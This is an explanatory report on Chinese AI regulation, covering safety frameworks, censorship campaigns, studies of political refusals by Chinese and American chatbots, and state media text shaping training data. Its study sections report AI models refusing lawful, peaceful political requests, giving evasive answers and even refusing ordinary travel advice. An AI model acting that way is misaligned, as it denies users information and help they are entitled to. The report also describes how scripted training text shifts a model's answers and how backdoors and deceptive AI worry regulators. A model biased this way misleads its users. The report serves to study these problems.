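Chinese regulators and their advisers worry about the dangers that "AI safety" usually refers to in English. The 2024 document told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and about the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But it set no passing mark for any of these risks, and the national standard dropped the chapter containing the warning.

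Such dangers get far more attention in a separate series of documents. On 9 September 2024 TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as a "toolbox" of risks and countermeasures without the force of law. Version 2.0 followed a year later. It still covered the "information content risks" that usually concern the Party, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and the loss of control over AI. Version 2.0 also included a warning that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, China Daily (2025) reported.

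TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's guidance. Its basic approach is still to classify risks and match them with technical and administrative measures, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, described a system of company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

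In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology center, said that China still lacked adequate routine testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. The national standard already requires companies to look for backdoors, but Wang's remark suggests that regulators do not yet consider this enough.

Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* described a similar imbalance in early 2024. Public services had to pass a content review before launch, while companies mostly policed themselves on problems such as algorithmic discrimination. The tests have since added discrimination, but the broader imbalance remains. The start-up must show with numbers that its chatbot avoids subversive answers, while the standard sets no comparable threshold for deceiving users or helping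 someone build a weapon.

### After the launch

Once the chatbot is online, the start-up must display its filing number, monitor what people type and suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. The 2024 document set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, but the 2025 standard lets the start-up choose its own. If the chatbot gives an illegal answer, the start-up has to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities, who can suspend the service in serious cases.

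In early August 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese App Store, the first large removal of such apps. The developer of one, OpenCat, published Apple's notice, which cited content illegal in China and the permits that services like ChatGPT needed there. Formally, this was largely a licensing matter, but it also had a political effect because Chinese users lost an easy way to reach foreign models that no Chinese regulator had tested.

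In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against AI abuse. It was part of Qinglang (清朗, "clear and bright"), the agency's long-running series of internet clean-ups. In the first phase, regulators acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items and penalized over 3,700 accounts. They were looking for services that had not made the required filing and for apps that digitally undressed people in photographs or cloned voices without consent.

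The 2026 campaign was much larger. By early September, regulators had removed more than 5.61 million items, penalized over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). But in July the CAC had already reported over 6 million items and 14,000 AI products for the first phase alone, according to the July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊* by the law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所). Because a running total can't fall, the September figures must count something different, perhaps only a later phase.

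Very little of what the CAC has made public about the 2026 campaign is openly political. Its stated targets were AI-made falsehoods, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. The examples it published included accounts that used face- and voice-swapping to pose as public figures, and AI characters with sexually explicit dialogue. Regulators in many countries would want to stop these things. But the CAC did not divide the 5.61 million items by type, and "false information" in China can include true reports that embarrass officials. Beijing's regulators also told platforms to get better at detecting new variants of banned material, which could include disguised pornography or the puns people use to discuss politics. The totals therefore can't show how much political speech the campaign removed. They also exclude much of the political control over chatbots, which happens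 earlier, in training and filing.

The NRTA's work on video is harder to classify. In December 2024 it told platforms to remove AI-altered versions of classic dramas, such as clips that turned a story of palace intrigue into a gunfight. Merits & Tree's January 2026 issue lists a special campaign against such videos that the NRTA began that month. The campaign also covered dramas about revolutionary history and heroes. A studio might welcome the removal of a clip that abuses its work, but protecting revolutionary heroes from parody is political censorship, and the NRTA is under the Department's formal leadership.

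The police deal with individual users. In August 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published 14 cases of online rumors that had harmed businesses, several involving AI (Xinhua, *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses*, 2026). A man in Henan made a fake video of a car crash and posted it on Douyin, ByteDance's video app in China. Another man, in Jiangsu, claimed that a company's real video of a drifting car was AI-generated. Most of those involved received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges. None of the cases that Xinhua described involved criticism of the government.

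The people behind an AI service can face heavier penalties. In January 2026, a court heard the appeal in what Merits & Tree calls China's first case of an AI service provider receiving a criminal sentence over pornographic content.

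## What Chinese models refuse, what state media adds to training data, and what compliance costs

Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political rights, said in its 2023 report on internet freedom that Chinese chatbots would not discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown and repeated the Party's claims about Taiwan. Researchers have since measured how common such answers are by asking Chinese and American models the same questions.

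### How often the models refuse

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events that censors had suppressed on social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and topics from Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had individually blocked. Most models answered each question in 100 separate conversations.

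BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

Some answers were wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were in the same range as the American models, at about 8 percent. Errors are harder to interpret than refusals, because a model trained on very little text about Liu may be guessing. Censorship could still be the cause if it kept text about him off the Chinese internet.

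Pan and Xu tested two innocent explanations for the refusals. Chinese models might refuse more because they learned from Chinese text, which decades of censorship have thinned out. If so, asking the questions in English should close much of the gap with American models. Every model refused somewhat less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Chinese models might also be weaker or built for different customers. To test this, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on topics that the censored search engine Baidu still covers. The gap was much smaller on these questions, so general weakness can't explain most of the overall gap.

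None of this proves that regulation caused the refusals, as Pan and Xu acknowledge. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect and refused least of the four Chinese models, which suggests regulation may have played a part. But ChatGLM also came from a university, and its makers may have had different priorities. The models are also old. Three of the four Chinese ones date from 2023 and the fourth from early 2025. The tests used developer interfaces, so they didn't cover the public apps, which can also delete a conversation or suspend an account.

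ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that University of Southern California researchers gave DeepSeek's R1 model more than 600 sensitive questions. Under 2 percent produced no answer, but over 11 percent of the answers did not match the question or the model's own written reasoning. The figure of under 2 percent doesn't contradict Pan and Xu's 36 percent, since they used different questions and counted apologies as refusals.

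ChinaFile also describes a test in which the China Media Project, an independent research group, got Alibaba's Qwen3 to list the guidelines it would follow when answering questions about China's international reputation. They included focusing on China's achievements and avoiding negative statements. This is close to a definition of positive energy, although models don't always describe their own instructions accurately.

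### The same request in Beijing and Atlanta

A model with a high refusal rate might just be cautious about everything. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, using newer models including Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

One test matched requests for help with authoritarian abuses, such as rigging an election, with non-political harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points wider on the political requests. But the test involved only eight models, and randomly shuffling the "Chinese" and "American" labels among them produces a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time (p = 0.243). The difference also disappears when GPT-4o and Gemini are excluded. The test therefore doesn't show that Chinese models are especially likely to refuse political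 requests in general.

The second experiment is much more informative. Liu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the city names and the word for the government, so that a petition in Beijing became the same petition in Atlanta or an invented town. They also varied whether the request involved organizing people or just expressing an opinion, and whether it supported or opposed the government.

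| Request, in English | Chinese models refused | American models refused |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organizes people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Only expresses an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

General caution can't explain a jump of 62 points when only the place changes. Kimi, for instance, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese.

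The effect of organizing is smaller, at 27 points, but it extends even to requests that support the government. Chinese models refused 54 percent of requests to organize people *in support of* the government, against 24 percent of requests that merely praised it. Earlier research on Chinese social media found a similar pattern, with censors tolerating much harsh criticism but removing posts that might lead people to act together. The legal test regulators use to decide which services need a security assessment also refers to "social mobilization capacity".

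But the models were less discriminating than the human censors. They refused 42 percent of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone, even though three of the four Chinese models, when asked to classify such requests, correctly classified 95 percent of them as involving no mobilization. This pattern fits the caution that vague rules produce in newsrooms, but Liu and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as the training data or a side effect of ordinary safety training.

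Repeating the experiment in Chinese barely changed the effect of organizing, but it reduced the effect of setting a request in China to about 20 points. The models were also more evasive in Chinese, where 23 percent of their political answers neither refused nor really helped, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting only refusals therefore underestimates how often Chinese users don't get an answer.

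American models, which the CAC doesn't regulate, were also warier of requests about China, as the table shows. Meta's Oversight Board found a similar pattern when it tested ten models from five American companies and DeepSeek. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism of countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent for freer countries, Mia Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping, and likewise for the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand, but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests. Some models cited local criminal law in their reasoning, which suggests that a state's speech laws can affect a model's answers simply because its training data describes them.

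### State media in the training data

A language model can also learn the Party's wording without being tested by a regulator. Models learn from huge collections of web pages, and Chinese state media publish a lot of text that anyone can copy for free.

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues measured how much state media text ends up in training data. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for long stretches of wording that also appeared in two sets of articles. One set contained about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed official scripts, including scripts from the Central Propaganda Department. The other contained about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying Xi Jinping Thought that Alibaba built, reportedly with the Department.

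More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 percent of the total and 41 times the number of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, about 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked the official sites would still collect most of them.

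To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team further trained three copies of Llama 2, an American model originally trained on little Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted articles, another on other state-controlled news about the same subjects and from the same dates, and the third on ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two copies' answers also shifted in the government's favor, but less.

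When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy further trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered yes. The copy further trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy".

This is good evidence of cause and effect, at least in one small model, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial chatbot. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026) cautions that models tend to be influenced most by the data they are trained on last, and here the scripted articles came late. Commercial developers also don't disclose their mix of training data.

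The team therefore looked for indirect signs in American products. When given the first ten words of phrases typical of state media, commercial models completed 3 to almost 10 percent of them from memory. The team also asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer was which, judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China's government 75 percent of the time. On subjects unrelated to China, they split about evenly. When another AI model did the judging, it rated the Chinese answer more favorable to the government 84 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus. The team later repeated its analyses on newer models and got the same overall result.

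Some of the difference between languages may exist because people writing in Chinese might view China more favorably even without state media. A comparison of 37 other countries, each home to most speakers of its language, makes the state media explanation more convincing. The less free a country's press was, the more prompts in its language tended to produce answers that favored its government.

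Waight and colleagues found no evidence that any government had set out to influence the models this way. The Department wrote its scripts for newspaper readers, and they ended up in the models' training data by accident.

### Text supplied on purpose

Chinese institutions now also supply training text deliberately. People's Daily Online, which sells content review to AI developers, has built a "mainstream values corpus" (主流价值语料库) for training models. Developers seldom publish their sources in enough detail to show whether they use the corpus.

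A larger effort comes from the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry body that the CAC supervises. It released the fourth version of its Chinese Internet Basic Corpus on 15 September 2026, according to TMTPost's (钛媒体) *中文互联网基础语料4.0发布，数据量120GB* (2026). The association plans to keep expanding the corpus with the national computer emergency response center. IT Home's (IT之家) *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026) describes the corpus as "trusted" data for training large models. "Trusted" could mean politically safe or, just as easily, free of spam and errors.

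The corpus is 120 gigabytes, or about 40 billion characters if it is all plain Chinese text. That is well under 1 percent of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. A developer who mixed the corpus in with the rest of the training data would probably notice little difference. It could matter more if used near the end of training, as in the Llama experiment.

Rules on what to leave out probably affect more text than these collections add. CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation of a draft standard for training data, shows that the draft treats removing criticism of Party rule and material that makes China look bad as part of safety. The government issued the final version in April 2025. A developer who follows it will raise the share of official text in the training data, even without adding any.

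State media have built their own models, mainly for newsrooms. China Media Group, the state broadcaster, launched one with the Shanghai AI Laboratory in July 2023 to help produce programs. The most overtly ideological model came from the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC institute that later worked on the AI Safety Governance Framework. In May 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that the institute had trained a chatbot on Xi Jinping Thought and other official material. It could answer questions, draft reports and translate, but only the institute was using it at the time. Its training data shows what officials consider ideal, but it is a poor guide to public chatbots, whose developers need far more text than the Party has written.

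### Do the rules hold Chinese AI back?

In 2023, many observers expected censorship to severely limit Chinese AI. Baidu used only recorded demonstrations when it presented Ernie Bot that year, and testers soon found that the chatbot avoided sensitive subjects. According to ChinaFile, Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, predicted that Chinese models were unlikely to "approach the level of ChatGPT" because of censorship.

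ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* explains that varied training data makes a model more capable but also more likely to write something the authorities forbid. A company that restricts its training data to avoid this might therefore have a less capable model.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American models at what the company said was a fraction of the cost. Party and state media publicized its success. State television showed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, at a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day of the release. The research firm Graphika found Chinese diplomats and state media promoting the idea that DeepSeek had challenged American dominance. By May, a state media editorial quoted by ChinaFile was contrasting China's "openness and tolerance" in technology with American sanctions and protectionism. That argument was easy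 to make abroad because anyone could download DeepSeek's model for free, although the model would not answer the question "Who is Xi Jinping?"

By spring 2026, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, both had models in the top 12 of the LiveBench ranking, at much lower prices than their American rivals, according to Bloomberg's *Why China's Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still offered the best models.

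Xu's prediction was clearly wrong, but the rules could still account for some of the remaining gap. People in the industry mostly blame a shortage of computing power. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said at a meeting in January 2026 that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much computing power, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. John Liu reported from the same meeting that Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at below 20 percent. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a US House committee, also named computing power and capital as the industry's main constraints.

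By late November 2026, new American limits on the use of overseas data centers were delaying Chinese model releases, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5, and threatening to widen the gap, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have also made it harder for rivals to train on their models' answers.

The industry's explanation warrants some caution, because Chinese executives can complain about American chip controls much more safely than about censorship. A comparison of downloadable models doesn't depend on what executives say. ChinaFile reported in early 2026 that nine of the 15 best downloadable models evaluated by the research firm Artificial Analysis were Chinese. The content rules evidently did not stop Chinese companies from leading that category, although these companies faced less competition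 there because most leading American companies keep their best models closed.

Compliance still takes money and time. Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, warned in a filing that regulators might not always find it compliant, which could have "significant legal, financial and operational consequences", according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, and the warning gives no figure. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post, *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown*, points out that the big technology companies have years of experience with censorship and often pay the same contractors who handled it for their social media.

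A newcomer has neither advantage and may also wait months for its first filing number, while an established lab can usually release a new version under an existing one. The rules may therefore do more to protect large Chinese companies from small ones than to hold back the industry's best models.

Compliance also makes models withhold political information, which most rankings wouldn't show because they test skills like mathematics and coding. A model can do very well on them while refusing to say who Liu Xiaobo was. Many foreign businesses don't mind, because their customers ask about things like late deliveries and canceled subscriptions. These businesses can also download a model and alter it, as the American company Perplexity did with R1 to remove its political censorship. People who use the official apps in China get the version the regulator approved.

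Yaqiu Wang, a researcher at the University of Chicago, argues in ChinaFile that political censorship will also worsen answers on nonpolitical subjects. There is little systematic evidence for this so far, but Pan and Xu found one example when DeepSeek refused to give them travel advice about Mutianyu, a popular section of the Great Wall. Their best guess was that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong triggered the refusal.
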